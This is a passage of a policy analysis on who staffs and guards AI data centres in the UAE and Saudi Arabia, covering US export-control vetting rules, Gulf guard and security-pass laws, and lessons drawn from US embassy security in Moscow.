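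The official announcement of the wider campus, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), is less specific. Under the plan it describes, G42 will build the campus, "several US companies" will help operate it, and the computing will be reserved for large US cloud companies and approved cloud providers.

"Operate" can describe the work of both an engineer in Texas who restarts a server over the network and a technician in Abu Dhabi who replaces its power supply. The table separates the announced roles from what can be inferred from them about each job.

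| Job | Announced role | What it suggests about employer, nationality and place |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster and key administrators | OpenAI and Oracle operate the cluster | Staff of those two companies; many could work from the United States |
| Remote-hands technicians | OpenAI and Oracle operate the cluster | Oracle or a contractor; on site; mostly third-country nationals |
| Equipment vendors' engineers | Nvidia supplies the servers and Cisco is a partner | Vendors' staff or local agents, of mixed nationality; on site when needed |
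| Power and cooling staff | Khazna develops the site | Khazna or a maintenance contractor; on site; mostly third-country nationals |
| Badge-office staff and guards | G42 builds the cluster; the UAE has promised controlled access to the technology | Khazna or a guard company for the outer gate, perhaps the operators for the data halls |
| Cleaners | Khazna develops the site | A contractor; on site; almost all third-country nationals |

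The inference about administrators is the strongest, because companies that operate a cluster need privileged access to it and OpenAI has strong reason to keep control of its own weights. It is less clear how OpenAI and Oracle divide the work. Oracle, as a cloud company, may run the machines while OpenAI runs the models on them. Oracle's administrators could then reach the weights unless software or hardware kept them out, so a rule covering only OpenAI's staff would miss some of the people with potential access.

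The announced roles give little indication of technicians' nationality. Most will probably be third-country nationals, judging by the labour market, where foreigners hold roughly 98 percent of private jobs. An operator could instead send Americans to Abu Dhabi, at much higher cost. A US export licence, or the US rule of July 2026 on exports to the UAE, could also change the staffing by setting conditions on who does the work.

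Responsibility for issuing badges is the hardest to assign. In leased data centres, the landlord commonly controls the gate and the tenant controls the doors of its own halls. If the companies follow that practice at Stargate UAE, Khazna, a G42 subsidiary, will decide who enters the grounds and the operators will decide who gets near the servers. If Khazna also issues the badges for the halls, a company controlled by the national security adviser will keep the list of who may open which door, and the badge clerk's nationality would make little difference to that.

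The Straits Times reports that G42 will probably spread the later phases over several sites because of this year's war with Iran. One team of administrators could run all the sites remotely, but each site would need its own technicians and guards day and night. Using several sites would therefore mainly add jobs that third-country nationals usually hold.

### What G42 and Microsoft told researchers

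G42 already has a similar arrangement with Microsoft, and more is known about its controls. In late 2024, US researchers travelled to the UAE, toured one of the joint data centres and interviewed senior people at both companies. The UAE embassy in Washington helped arrange some of the meetings. Four of the researchers described the visit in *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions*, published by CSIS, a Washington think tank.

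G42 and Khazna were building three data centres for Microsoft's Azure cloud service, with a combined capacity of 160 megawatts. Microsoft would operate the computing, so the division of work was close to the one at Stargate UAE. Khazna's second owner was the state-owned telecoms company e&, which held 40 percent as of 2021 and has continued to work with the Chinese company Huawei.

G42 gave the researchers documents listing its controls, which included policies on personnel and campus security, the conditions of US export licences, and checks on customers, especially those training the most advanced models. G42 had also voluntarily adopted more than 100 controls from NIST's catalogue of security measures.

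Personnel security normally covers the vetting of staff, and campus security covers entry to the site. Neither the names of the policies nor the number of NIST controls shows whether a Pakistani technician needs an escort or whether an Emirati engineer can hold an administrator's password. The NIST catalogue has several hundred controls, and a company can adopt 100 without choosing the ones on screening employees and supervising maintenance workers.

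The evidence on who administers the Microsoft-operated centres is indirect. CSIS cites a September 2024 press report that the centres use military-grade encryption and that US Defense Department contractors audit them for weaknesses China could exploit. Microsoft, as operator, presumably controls the administrators' accounts. G42 or Khazna staff would still have physical access to the buildings, and Microsoft's control of the accounts does not establish the nationality of its own administrators.

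Both companies' representatives said that security at the centre matched typical US commercial standards. The researchers found no evidence against this, but both companies wanted Washington to approve more chip exports. Visitors also can't judge the quality of background checks from a tour, although they can see locked doors and cameras. CSIS considered there to be too little detail about implementation to show whether the controls could deal with a hostile state. It also asked whether commercial-grade security would be enough anywhere, including in the United States, as models become more capable.

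One G42 executive complained that compliance had made the company's costs too high and was driving customers to rivals with looser rules. Careful vetting and escorts add to such costs, so a data-centre company has a commercial reason to do no more than its licence or customers require.

The UAE also worries about foreign administrators. G42's cloud subsidiary, Core42, encrypts customers' data on the shared Azure system, and G42 said that a foreign government using its legal powers over the cloud provider would get data it could not read. This is meant to let an American company run the machines without giving the American government access to Emirati secrets. OpenAI has the reverse problem in Abu Dhabi, where it has to run its model in a building that an Emirati company controls.

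A nationality test can establish little about a person. According to CSIS, G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, gave up US citizenship and became an Emirati citizen. An Emiratisation inspector would now count him as a citizen, and a contract that reserved jobs for US citizens would exclude him, although changing citizenship did not change his skills, contacts or past.

### Emirati training and the case for sovereign operators

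Nafis, the main public scheme for getting Emiratis into private companies, subsidises their employment, supports training and runs a platform for jobseekers. The government has extended it to 2040. About 190,000 Emiratis work in the private sector, at more than 32,000 companies, and more than 95 percent of the companies covered by the quotas met their targets, according to Ata in *Record milestone*. That is an average of about six Emiratis per company, so an operator looking for Emirati engineers has many competitors.

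In 2026 the council that runs Nafis announced that it would put less weight on the number of Emiratis hired and more on the quality of their jobs, with AI-supported education and training for future careers (Rasheed, *Nafis 2026 introduces 5 AI-enabled priorities to measure the quality of Emiratisation*). This could help an AI campus, but the policy covers the whole economy and is not a training course for data-centre technicians.

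Other efforts focus more on AI itself than on running a data centre. The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi builds its own models and has opened a research laboratory in Silicon Valley. The plan for the new campus includes a science park. *U.S.-UAE AI Cooperation* (Hussain, 2026) recommends using the UAE's talent development hub to fill gaps in training and AI expertise. But a university laboratory mainly produces researchers, and a cluster also needs people who can diagnose a failed network card at any hour. An operator would probably have to train many of those people itself.

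The UAE has more experienced workers to draw on in power and cooling. CSIS notes that the oil industry gave the country an experienced engineering workforce, and that it connected four nuclear reactors to the grid in just under 12 years. Much of that workforce may be foreign too, but skills in running pumps, switchgear and backup generators transfer more easily to a data centre's power and cooling systems than to cluster administration.

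As in Saudi Arabia, one argument for training local operators is that the foreign ones could leave. That argument is stronger if public services come to depend on the cluster. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, has said Stargate UAE will have enough capacity to connect every government agency and commercial institution in the country to the most advanced models.

Emirati engineers could run the power, the cooling and the government's own cloud systems without access to OpenAI's model weights if OpenAI kept the encryption keys. This would protect the UAE against a shortage of foreign technicians, but OpenAI could still cut off the model by withdrawing the keys.

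To prepare for that case, the UAE would need its own model to run on the same chips. It could build on models such as the university's K2 and its Arabic-language model Jais, although they would be less capable than OpenAI's best. It would also need Emirati administrators who had already worked on a large cluster. The present quota does little to produce them, because it counts an Emirati in marketing the same as one with administrator access.

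## What US export rules have asked of data-centre staff

The United States cannot change Saudi or Emirati hiring law, but it controls exports of the chips an AI campus needs and can attach staffing conditions to its approval. It wrote such conditions in detail once, in January 2025. They screened workers mainly by past employer and did not require anyone to be American. The government never enforced them and has since rescinded the rule that contained them. Its present rule for the UAE approves companies and lets them choose their own workers.

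### The October 2024 scheme for approved data centres

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, keeps a list of "validated end users", foreign companies that can receive controlled goods without a separate licence for each shipment. In October 2024 it opened the list to data centres, on terms published in the Federal Register as *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024).

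An applicant had to describe its policies on employees' physical access (who may enter which room) and logical access (who may log in to which system). It also had to submit a personnel security plan, name its customers and agree to on-site reviews by US officials. The host government had to give the US government assurances about the safe use of the technology.

BIS did not specify what the personnel plan had to contain. An applicant could propose anything from a criminal-record check to months of interviews. Officials from several departments would judge whether the plan was enough, and could add conditions in the approval letter. BIS's examples of conditions included barring people who worked for organisations or countries "of concern", and people who worked for a party on the Entity List, a US list of foreign organisations subject to special export restrictions. Both conditions applied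 only to a person's current employer, so someone who had left a listed company a month earlier would have passed.

### Paragraph 18, clause by clause

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, a much larger set of controls. Among other changes, it added a control on model weights and split the approved data-centre scheme into universal and national approvals, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. Companies from the United States and its close allies could seek universal approval, which covered sites in many countries. A company such as G42 needed national approval, which also depended on an arrangement between its government and Washington.

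BIS put the conditions for both in Supplement No. 10 to part 748 of the export regulations. Paragraph 18 dealt with staff.

Its first clause required a plan for vetting everyone with access to the data centre or its systems, including cleaners, guards and administrators working from another continent. BIS again let the operator decide what the checks would cover.

The second clause covered only people with unescorted access to the data centre. The operator had to check their names against the US Treasury's sanctions lists. It also had to exclude anyone who had worked for an organisation on the Entity List or a sanctions list, or for the government, military or intelligence service of Macau or a country under a US arms embargo ("Country Group D:5", which includes China). People who had worked for other companies based in Macau or the embargoed countries could still get a post, but only after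 extra vetting for continuing ties or obligations that might lead them to act for such a company.

The last clause required a programme to detect and manage insider threats, following a guide from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. No other part of the paragraph dealt with what workers did after they were hired.

The table applies the second clause to five invented candidates for an unescorted post.

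| Candidate | Result under paragraph 18 |
|---|---|
| American who used to work for Huawei | Excluded, because Huawei is on the Entity List |
| Sudanese electrician who served in Sudan's army | Excluded, because Sudan is under a US arms embargo |
| Indian technician who worked for a Chinese company on no US list | Extra vetting for remaining ties |
| Chinese citizen who has worked only for US companies | Ordinary vetting |
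| Emirati former army officer | Ordinary vetting |

Paragraph 18 thus required neither US citizenship nor a security clearance. Elsewhere in the supplement, BIS applied its limits on chip transfers to "persons of any nationality" who worked for a listed party or an embargoed government. Nationality did matter under the paragraph on ownership, where officials were to consider whether a company's leaders and owners had worrying links to nationals of the embargoed countries.

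The Huawei exclusion would probably have affected the Gulf more than most places. Huawei has long supplied telecoms companies there, so some of the region's experienced network engineers have probably worked for it. BIS set no time limit, so the rule, read literally, could have barred an engineer from unescorted work for life because of one early job at Huawei.

The checks also had weaknesses. An employer can easily compare a name with a public sanctions list, but a CV will not show a past job with an intelligence service. The exclusions applied to unescorted access to "the VEU data center", and it is unclear whether that included remote access from abroad. If it did not, a remote administrator had to pass only the operator's own vetting, while an on-site technician with far less access to the model weights also had to pass the government's tests.

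Paragraph 18 did not bar Saudis or Emiratis from any job because of their nationality alone, so an operator could have met both its hiring quota and the US vetting rules with the same employees.

### Whether FedRAMP High added a nationality test

Paragraph 14 of the supplement required security consistent with FedRAMP High, the US government's strictest standard set of controls for unclassified cloud services. FedRAMP takes its controls from the NIST catalogue, and BIS named nine more from it.

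Several of the nine requirements applied to staff. One required round-the-clock guards at the entrances an operator designated, another extended personnel security rules to outside contractors, and a third based people's access on their role. None of the nine included a nationality test.

The NIST catalogue contains a citizenship control, PS-3(4), which requires an organisation to check that people with access to certain information meet a citizenship requirement the organisation sets. This control was not among the nine, and FedRAMP High does not include it. A US agency can still demand American staff through its own cloud contract.

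An accredited outside assessor had to attest each year that the operator met the controls in paragraph 14. BIS did not require this for paragraph 18, so outsiders would have reviewed an operator's background checks only where those checks overlapped with the NIST controls or when US officials inspected its records.

The supplement also tied these staff rules to model weights. An approved operator could store the most advanced controlled weights outside the United States and its close allies only if a company from one of those countries owned or operated the site and the site complied with paragraphs 14, 15 and 18. A Gulf building owned by Khazna and operated by Oracle could have qualified. Under paragraph 15, if someone could extract the weights through a connection in six months or less, the operator had to restrict that connection to a narrow, well-defined interface, which would have limited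 what a badly vetted employee could take.

### From non-enforcement to rescission

BIS never required operators to comply with paragraph 18. BIS (2025) set a compliance date of 15 May 2025 for most of the Diffusion Rule and 15 January 2026 for paragraphs 14, 15 and 18. On 13 May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

The detailed conditions on data-centre staff stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, although the government had already promised not to apply them. CustomsMobile's *Data Center VEU Authorization Guidelines* still reproduced Supplement No. 10 on 26 August 2026, and the eCFR listed the supplement under part 748.

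On 19 November 2026, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded the regulations that implemented the Diffusion Rule. Morrison Foerster's law-firm note *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says BIS removed "most" of the rule. Gayed's investment newsletter *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (2026) lists the framework for approved data centres in section 748.15 among the deletions.

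BIS very probably removed Supplement No. 10 too, since the Diffusion Rule created it and it has no purpose without the scheme. But section 748.15 and the supplement are separate texts, and "most" allows exceptions, so a company should confirm the deletion in the amended part 748 before relying on it. It is less clear whether BIS also removed the October 2024 scheme, which is older than the Diffusion Rule. If BIS removed only the January 2025 additions, applicants would again have to submit a personnel security plan. Gayed's description, however, suggests that BIS removed the whole data-centre framework.

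The main new restrictions in the November rule concern customers and destinations. Exporters now need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide large amounts of computing to companies based in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Data centres have to investigate who owns or controls their customers. The rule's summary of these duties lists no similar check on the people who service the servers.

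The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for US-based companies that meet reporting conditions. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, so supporters of staffing conditions can still propose them.

### The UAE rule approves companies

The UAE has had its own arrangement since 10 July 2026, under the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*. BIS-approved organisations can receive advanced AI chips there without a licence if the final recipient and all end users are approved.

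The approved US companies include Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, and their subsidiaries. UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, are also approved, but that approval does not cover their contractors or state-owned companies.

G42 and its cloud subsidiary Core42 are on the list until 6 April 2027, when their approval expires automatically unless BIS gives notice otherwise. If they have not become US companies by then, they will have to apply to stay on the list. The rule does not define what becoming a US company would involve. Reincorporating in Delaware would not by itself change who has access to a company's systems or who guards its sites.

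Other companies can apply, and the Secretary of Commerce has 30 days to decide in consultation with the Secretary of State and the national security adviser. BIS says its assessment includes a company's "compliance capabilities and track record". An applicant might offer its vetting policy as evidence, but the rule sets no staffing conditions. It doesn't require a vetting policy or personnel plan, exclude any employers or reserve any jobs for Americans.

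Khazna, which is developing the Stargate UAE site, is not in the table of approved companies. It may not need approval if it provides only the building and power, because it would then be neither the recipient nor a user of the chips. The same reasoning applies to the contractor that supplies guards or remote-hands technicians. These companies would choose many of the people on site without having to satisfy BIS about their own hiring.

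The November rule may have made it less clear whether companies that are not on the list need licences. In July, BIS continued to require licences for them under a worldwide licensing clause, but the November rule replaced that clause with requirements for particular destinations. The five newly added countries do not include the UAE, which the July rule had already removed from the group of countries with missile-related restrictions. Whether an unapproved company in Abu Dhabi still needs a licence therefore depends on the wording of the amended clause.

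### Licences, agreements and Congress

A chip licence could still contain the staffing conditions that the UAE rule lacks. BIS can attach terms to a licence, and in principle those terms could specify who may enter a data hall or hold an administrator's account. G42 told the CSIS researchers that its earlier US licences carried conditions.

US law generally keeps licence applications and their terms confidential. Any staffing terms in the chip licences for G42 and Humain would therefore stay private unless the government or the companies released them. The lack of published staffing terms doesn't show that none exist, or that any reserve jobs for Americans.

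The July rule gives BIS fewer opportunities to set such terms in the UAE, because approved companies do not need a chip licence to which BIS could attach conditions. The rule does not cover Saudi Arabia, which has long been in a group of countries for which BIS requires chip licences. A licence for a Saudi campus could therefore include a vetting requirement that OpenAI or Oracle would not face in Abu Dhabi.

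Staffing requirements could also come from agreements between governments. National Law Review's *Throwing Away Toaster* described signs of a country-by-country approach in the chip deals that Saudi Arabia and the UAE had reportedly negotiated around the time the Diffusion Rule was dropped. BIS says its July rule is consistent with the US-UAE framework of May 2025. To justify the rule, it cites the UAE's export-control system and the presence of a US export control officer in the country, but no commitment about data-centre workers. The framework may contain terms that the rule does not repeat.

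Congress could impose a staffing test by statute, which would apply to approved companies as well as licensed ones. Morrison Foerster mentions predictions of intense congressional oversight of chip policy, but the concern it describes is about chips reaching China rather than who works in the data centres.

### When showing technology to an employee is an export

If a company in the United States shows or describes controlled technology or source code to a foreign employee, US export law treats this as an export to the country of that person's most recent citizenship or permanent residence. Lawyers call this a "deemed export". The equivalent abroad is a "deemed re-export". For example, an Oracle manager in Abu Dhabi who shows controlled chip-design documents to an Indian engineer may need permission to send that technology to India.

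An Emirati engineer in the same meeting would raise only the question of whether the technology was allowed in the UAE. The Indian engineer's nationality also raises the question of whether it was allowed in India, even if both engineers have the same job and passed the same background check. A US green card would remove that second question, because its holder is a US person.

The regulations exempt some regular employees of companies already authorised to hold the technology. Depending on the circumstances, an employee can qualify by holding a security clearance from the host government, or after the employer has screened them for substantial contacts with arms-embargoed countries. An Emirati clearance can therefore help an employee qualify for the US exemption, but it does not entitle them to see classified US information.

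The UAE rule made it easier to release controlled technology to Emiratis. Approved organisations can now use the Strategic Trade Authorization licence exception for various controlled items, including deemed exports to UAE nationals, if they meet its conditions. G42 and Core42 are approved only for advanced computing items, not for this exception. The exception mainly benefits UAE agencies and the listed US companies, and it gives the US companies a small legal reason to prefer an Emirati to a third-country national for some technical work.

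Most on-site work would not involve a release of controlled technology. A technician does not learn how to design a power supply by replacing one, and a guard does not learn controlled information by seeing a closed server. An equipment vendor's engineer who has source code or detailed design documents is more likely to need a review.

For a short time, on paper, these rules could also have applied to model weights. The Diffusion Rule created a control-list entry, 4E091, that treated the weights of the most advanced closed models as controlled technology, so giving a foreign administrator a copy could have been a release that needed a licence. The November rule deleted 4E091, along with the related licence requirement and the definition of model weights, according to Gayed. No licence requirement now applies specifically to weights, whether the operator sends them to a Gulf campus or lets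 a foreign employee copy them there. Wider prohibitions remain, such as those on supporting weapons programmes or supplying listed organisations.

Using a model is different from receiving its weights. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley Rein, explains that BIS has historically not treated foreigners' use of software on a US server as an export, provided they cannot download it and receive no code, licence key or controlled technology. That description fits someone who chats with a model, but not a cluster administrator who can copy its files. Without an entry for weights on the export control list, however, the administrator's access usually requires no licence, so the model's owner has to rely on its own access controls and on trade-secret law.

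### The case for approving companies

BIS can enforce a rule against a company more easily than against a changing workforce. It can inspect Oracle's records or cut off its chip supply, and Oracle has a large business to lose. BIS would struggle to track every replacement electrician at a campus in Abu Dhabi. The company also knows which accounts can access the model weights, and it can change its controls when the system changes, without waiting for a new regulation.

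Approving companies also suits the main aim of the November rule. A Chinese company that evades the controls by renting computing power does so through a contract, and the data centre's management can investigate that customer. A lone technician cannot rent out thousands of chips unnoticed, so BIS can learn more about this kind of evasion from a customer's ownership than from a technician's nationality.

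Stricter conditions might also drive buyers elsewhere. Gayed argues in a newsletter that the Diffusion Rule pushed allied governments towards non-US suppliers. The newsletter was recommending Nvidia's shares, which gave Gayed a reason to welcome looser controls, and Gayed's complaint was about limits on computing power and control of weights, not background checks. A requirement to hire only Americans would be much more likely than paragraph 18 to offend a host government, because it would bar the host's own citizens from the jobs.

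One objection to approving whole companies is that stealing model weights may take only one or two people. Microsoft's place on the approved list does not establish who holds its encryption keys in the UAE or whether its technicians are escorted. Two approved companies could make opposite choices on these matters and keep the same legal status. They could also use the same guard contractor, which BIS had not asked about. A company with good incentives overall may still fail to secure a particular post, especially if theft would be hard to detect and careful vetting is expensive.

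Company approval is a reasonable way to keep chips away from Chinese companies. But to protect model weights from theft, BIS would need to know who can decrypt the weights, who can approve a change to that access, and who can touch a running server alone.

A US export approval could specify controls for key administrators and unescorted technicians without requiring a review of every worker, leaving cleaners and office staff to the employer. The October 2024 scheme came close by requiring an access policy and a personnel plan, but it set no minimum standard. If the administrators worked in the United States, such a condition would affect Gulf hiring mainly for technicians.

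## Security guards under Gulf law and at US embassies

Saudi law reserves private guard jobs for Saudi citizens, so an American company cannot put American guards at the gates of a Saudi AI campus. Abu Dhabi lets foreigners work as guards but licenses each one. Both governments also vet other workers at sites they consider critical, and those workers could include the American company's own staff. The US government has a similar problem at its embassies, where it hires local guards for the outer perimeter and uses Americans with security clearances for the areas that hold secrets.

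### Guards in Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia's 2005 guard law requires all private guards, and all other employees of guard companies, to be Saudi. Saudis must also own these companies outright, so an American operator cannot set up its own guard subsidiary. It can hire guards directly, but only Saudis who hold an individual licence.

The guard law is stricter than Nitaqat. A guard company with 80 Saudis among 100 employees would reach Nitaqat's medium green band and still break the guard law.

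Sources differ on which version of the Saudi guard law applies. Saudipedia's *Law of Private Security Services* (2025), an entry in a Saudi online encyclopedia, says the kingdom issued a new law in 2022. But the central bank's rulebook entry, SAMA's *Law of Private Security Services* (2007), still lists the 2005 law as in force. The nationality rule seems to be the same in both versions. In July 2022 the public prosecution restated that all guards and guard-company employees must be Saudi, according to Saudi Gazette (2022). It listed penalties of up to SAR 50,000 (about $13,300), a month's closure and loss of the licence. Saudipedia gives the maximum fine as SAR 50,000 in one place and SAR 500,000 in another.

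In Saudi Arabia, no organisation may post guards without a licence from Public Security, the national police, according to Okaz. Some organisations must have guards, including banks, hotels, hospitals and large shopping centres. Gulf News' *Saudi Arabia tightens private security law, mandates 24-hour guards for key sectors* reports that the interior ministry has extended compulsory round-the-clock guarding to 15 categories of establishment. An AI campus would need a licence for its guards even if it fell outside these categories.

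The central bank (SAMA) sets terms for guard contracts at banks, which show the kind of checks a client can demand. Its circular requires guards to have certificates from an approved training centre. Another SAMA text, apparently part of the same circular, requires proof that guards have no criminal record and lists firearms and batons among the equipment a site may need. An AI company could write similar training and record checks into its own contract, but it would need official permission for any weapons.

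Clients can also influence guards' pay. Saudi Gazette reports that government and semi-government bodies may not use guard companies that pay their guards less than SAR 4,500 (about $1,200) a month. A private operator could set a higher minimum, which would make its guards somewhat harder to bribe.

It is less clear whether an American could work as an escort inside the data halls. The 2005 law defines a guard as someone assigned to protect a site's people and property from theft and assault. An American who follows technicians to stop them from stealing drives might fit that definition. The operator could give escort duty to engineers who also supervise the technical work, but it would need Saudi legal advice on whether they would still count as guards.

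A similar restriction may apply to people who monitor the network. Saudi Arabia's National Cybersecurity Authority licenses companies that monitor other organisations' systems for attacks. According to *Saudi National Cybersecurity Authority publishes new regime*, a note by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, these companies must provide the service from inside the kingdom, and their licensed analysts apparently have to be Saudi. An operator that bought this service would show its security logs to Saudi analysts. It might avoid that by monitoring its own systems from the United States, since the licences are for companies that serve others.

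### Guards in Abu Dhabi

The UAE's *Federal Law No. (37) of 2006 Concerning Private Security Companies* has no nationality rule. A guard company and each person it appoints, including managers and consultants, need security approval from the authorities. The law leaves the detailed conditions to separate regulations. The interior minister can cancel a company's approval if it no longer meets those conditions, and the authorities can inspect its staff records at any time.

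In practice, many guards are foreigners. Secure Mind Hub's *ASSD or PSBD License Process in UAE (Security Guard)* (2026) lists a residence visa and a police clearance among the requirements for an Abu Dhabi guard licence. It is an anonymous blog and so a weak source, but the visa requirement implies that foreigners can apply. The National's *The guards who keep 60,000 immigrant workers safe* describes an Indian guard working in the emirate's labour camps.

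Clients have sometimes pushed guard companies to hire citizens. Abu Dhabi Police's *Ministry of Interior appreciates the cooperation of government departments* (2010) counted 35 licensed companies with 17,000 staff, and an official praised government departments that had used their contracts for this purpose. An AI company could use its contract to ask for guards of a particular background, although each guard would still need the authorities' approval.

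The limits on weapons are much tighter. The UAE government's *Maintaining safety and security* explains that only UAE citizens can get a licence to carry a weapon, and that even licence holders may not carry one in a "vital facility". A foreign guard at Stargate UAE would therefore be unarmed. If the authorities class the campus as a vital facility, Emirati guards would be unarmed too, and the site would depend for armed protection on the police or armed forces, whom the weapons law exempts.

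A guard company also needs the right class of licence for the site. The UAE's *Cabinet Resolution No. (48) Of 2019 Regarding the Fees for Services* lists a separate licence for vital installations, with a fee of AED 20,000 (about $5,400).

### When the host vets the American staff

The High Commission for Industrial Security has overseen security at Saudi Arabia's oil and industrial sites since 1977. The interior minister chairs its board, which includes the heads of intelligence and state security. Saudipedia's *High Commission for Industrial Security* (2025) lists 13 sectors that the commission supervises, including electricity, petroleum, water, ports and military industries. Data centres are not on the list, but a campus with its own power station might come partly under the commission.

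A newer Saudi rule may involve another authority. MENA Startup Digest's *Saudi Arabia Approves New Requirements for Commercial Data Centers* reports that the municipalities ministry set requirements for these centres in September 2026, including approval from Civil Defense and "the relevant supervising authority". That authority could be the communications regulator or a security body, but only a security body would be likely to take much interest in individual workers.

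The rules of Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, show what vetting at a protected Saudi site can involve. Its *Service contractor background investigation guidelines* (2025) require contractors to get a criminal-record clearance for each worker through Absher, a government online platform. A foreigner who needs an Aramco identity card must also have a security clearance from the last country of residence. An Indian technician arriving after five years in Qatar would need the clearance from Qatar, so the check could miss any record in India.

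Aramco also requires contractors to screen the social media of everyone who needs the card for extremism, threats to national security, and posts that offend "religious values" or "public morals". An American engineer with an excellent security record could fail the screening because of an old joke. An AI campus need not adopt Aramco's terms, but a state-controlled partner such as Humain might want something similar.

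Abu Dhabi set up an authority in 2007 to protect its vital facilities and set the rules for workers' security permits, as Gulf News' *New authority will protect key facilities* reported at the time. Its successor, the Critical Infrastructure and Coastal Protection Authority (CICPA), operates under the armed forces. CICPA issues a pass only after its own security clearance, an Emirati decision unrelated to a US clearance, according to Schlüter Graf's *Carrying Out Business On ADNOC Facilities And CICPA Security Passes* (2019).

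Schlüter Graf and *CICPA passes*, a more recent guide by the corporate-services firm Sovereign Group, both include communications among the sites covered, but neither names data centres. Sovereign Group also describes a broad test of whether disrupting an organisation would affect Abu Dhabi's social or economic stability. The UAE government's *Critical Information Infrastructure Protection CIIP Policy* also treats information systems as critical if they support services the country relies on. A cluster that served every government agency, as Oracle's chairman has promised for Stargate UAE, would probably meet both descriptions. No public document shows that the authorities have put the campus under the pass system.

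If they did, the free-zone exemption from Emiratisation could lose much of its value. Schlüter Graf reported in 2019 that CICPA gave no passes to people on free-zone visas and normally accepted applications only from companies licensed on the Abu Dhabi mainland. An exception for some free-zone companies covered only the state oil company's sites. An operator whose technicians needed passes might therefore have to employ them through a mainland company, which would have to meet the Emirati quota.

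A pass system also lets the host state veto individual workers. If CICPA refused a pass to an American technician, the operator would have to send someone else, however thoroughly it had vetted the first. The Emirati armed forces would also learn from the applications who works in the data halls, which is useful to anyone who wants to recruit an insider.

### How US embassies divide the work

Locally hired guards protect the outside of US embassies. The U.S. Department of State's *Foreign Affairs Handbook Volume 12 Handbook 7* (2001) describes them as an initial barrier that deters attackers and raises the alarm. Marines guard the interior. An archived edition of the U.S. Department of State's *Foreign Affairs Manual Volume 12* generally restricts the Marines to US diplomatic property and forbids embassies to use them as receptionists or janitors, or to put them in charge of supervising the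 civilian guards.

Classified material stays in "controlled access areas". The department's manual divides these into restricted areas, where staff may handle classified papers, and core areas for intelligence, codes and security equipment. A local guard can therefore guard the gate without entering the most sensitive rooms.

Construction sites need different people, because builders have to enter rooms that will later be secret. The U.S. Department of State (2021) sought bids for up to three contracts to supply guards and "construction surveillance technicians", all Americans with top-secret clearances. Their job was to control access, keep out forbidden materials and watch uncleared construction workers. Workable's job advertisement *Cleared American Guard (CAG)* also lists monitoring the construction company's own uncleared guards.

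### The rules for secure rooms abroad

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Intelligence Community Directive 705* governs the rooms in which US agencies keep their most closely held intelligence. It also requires rooms under an ambassador's authority to meet the State Department's overseas security standards. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* gives the practical detail. The July 2021 version appears to be the current one, and NAVFAC Far East, a US Navy construction command, still cited it in October 2024.

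The specifications sort foreign locations into three categories by the threat of technical spying and, where the threat is high, the vulnerability of the building. American citizens and companies normally do the general construction, though the companion standard, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *ICS 705-1*, specifies "US persons", a wider group. Officials can approve foreign builders if they add safeguards, but not workers from countries on the US government's prohibited lists.

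The requirements become stricter when workers start to close up walls, because someone could then hide a device. At sites outside an embassy's control, such as military bases, only Americans with a secret clearance may do this finishing work in the lowest threat category, and they need a top-secret clearance in the other two. Construction surveillance technicians, who know both surveillance and the building trades, watch any uncleared workers. A project does not need these technicians if all its workers have top-secret clearances.

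Local guards may search workers and their toolboxes, but US officials set the procedures and cleared American guards supervise the searches. If guards without a US clearance control the entrance, an American with at least a secret clearance must supervise them, and they may not enter the site unescorted.

Similar rules apply to materials. Cleared Americans can buy some ordinary supplies locally if they pick them at random. These purchases can make up at most 35 percent of a project's general building materials in the lowest threat category and 25 percent in the others. Buyers of hard-to-inspect items should not tell the supplier what the items are for or keep returning to the same shop. Other hard-to-inspect items must travel under constant escort or in tamper-evident containers.

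Maintenance poses the same risk after the building opens, and the U.S. Code (2017) has a separate section on using cleared personnel for repairs at diplomatic buildings abroad. Relying on cleared personnel would be a heavy burden for an AI campus, because a data centre needs far more frequent repairs than an embassy.

### The Moscow embassy

The United States agreed to let Soviet workers build the structure of its new embassy office building in Moscow, and work began in 1979. The workers cast concrete sections away from the site, where Americans could not watch them, and American inspectors later found listening devices embedded in the structure. In 1985 the United States stopped the work and shut the Soviet workers out.

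Politicians in Washington argued for years about whether to demolish the building. American contractors eventually removed the top two floors and built four new ones, using American workers with security clearances and materials shipped from the United States. The building opened in 2000, and the rebuild cost about $240 million.

At Stargate UAE, Khazna's contractors have access to the walls, floors and cable routes long before OpenAI or Oracle posts any guards. A spy would probably plant different devices there than in an embassy. A microphone in a data hall would record mostly fan noise, so a hidden network connection or a sensor on a power line could be more useful. An operator that could afford only a few construction inspectors would do best to put them where contractors lay cables and install power equipment.

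The final design of the US embassy in Moscow may also suit a campus. The Americans put the most secret work on floors they had built themselves, rather than trying to make the whole building trustworthy. A company could similarly use its own workers and materials to build a small room for its encryption-key equipment inside a hall that someone else had built. That would protect the keys, but not the copies of the model running on the chips outside the room.

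### Clayton Lonetree

Having American guards did not prevent leaks from the US embassy in Moscow either. Sergeant Clayton Lonetree, a US Marine with a security clearance, guarded the existing embassy in the mid-1980s. He began a relationship with a Soviet woman who worked there, and she introduced him to a KGB officer. He gave the KGB floor plans and information about embassy staff. In August 1987 a court martial convicted him of espionage and sentenced him to 30 years in prison, of which he served about nine.

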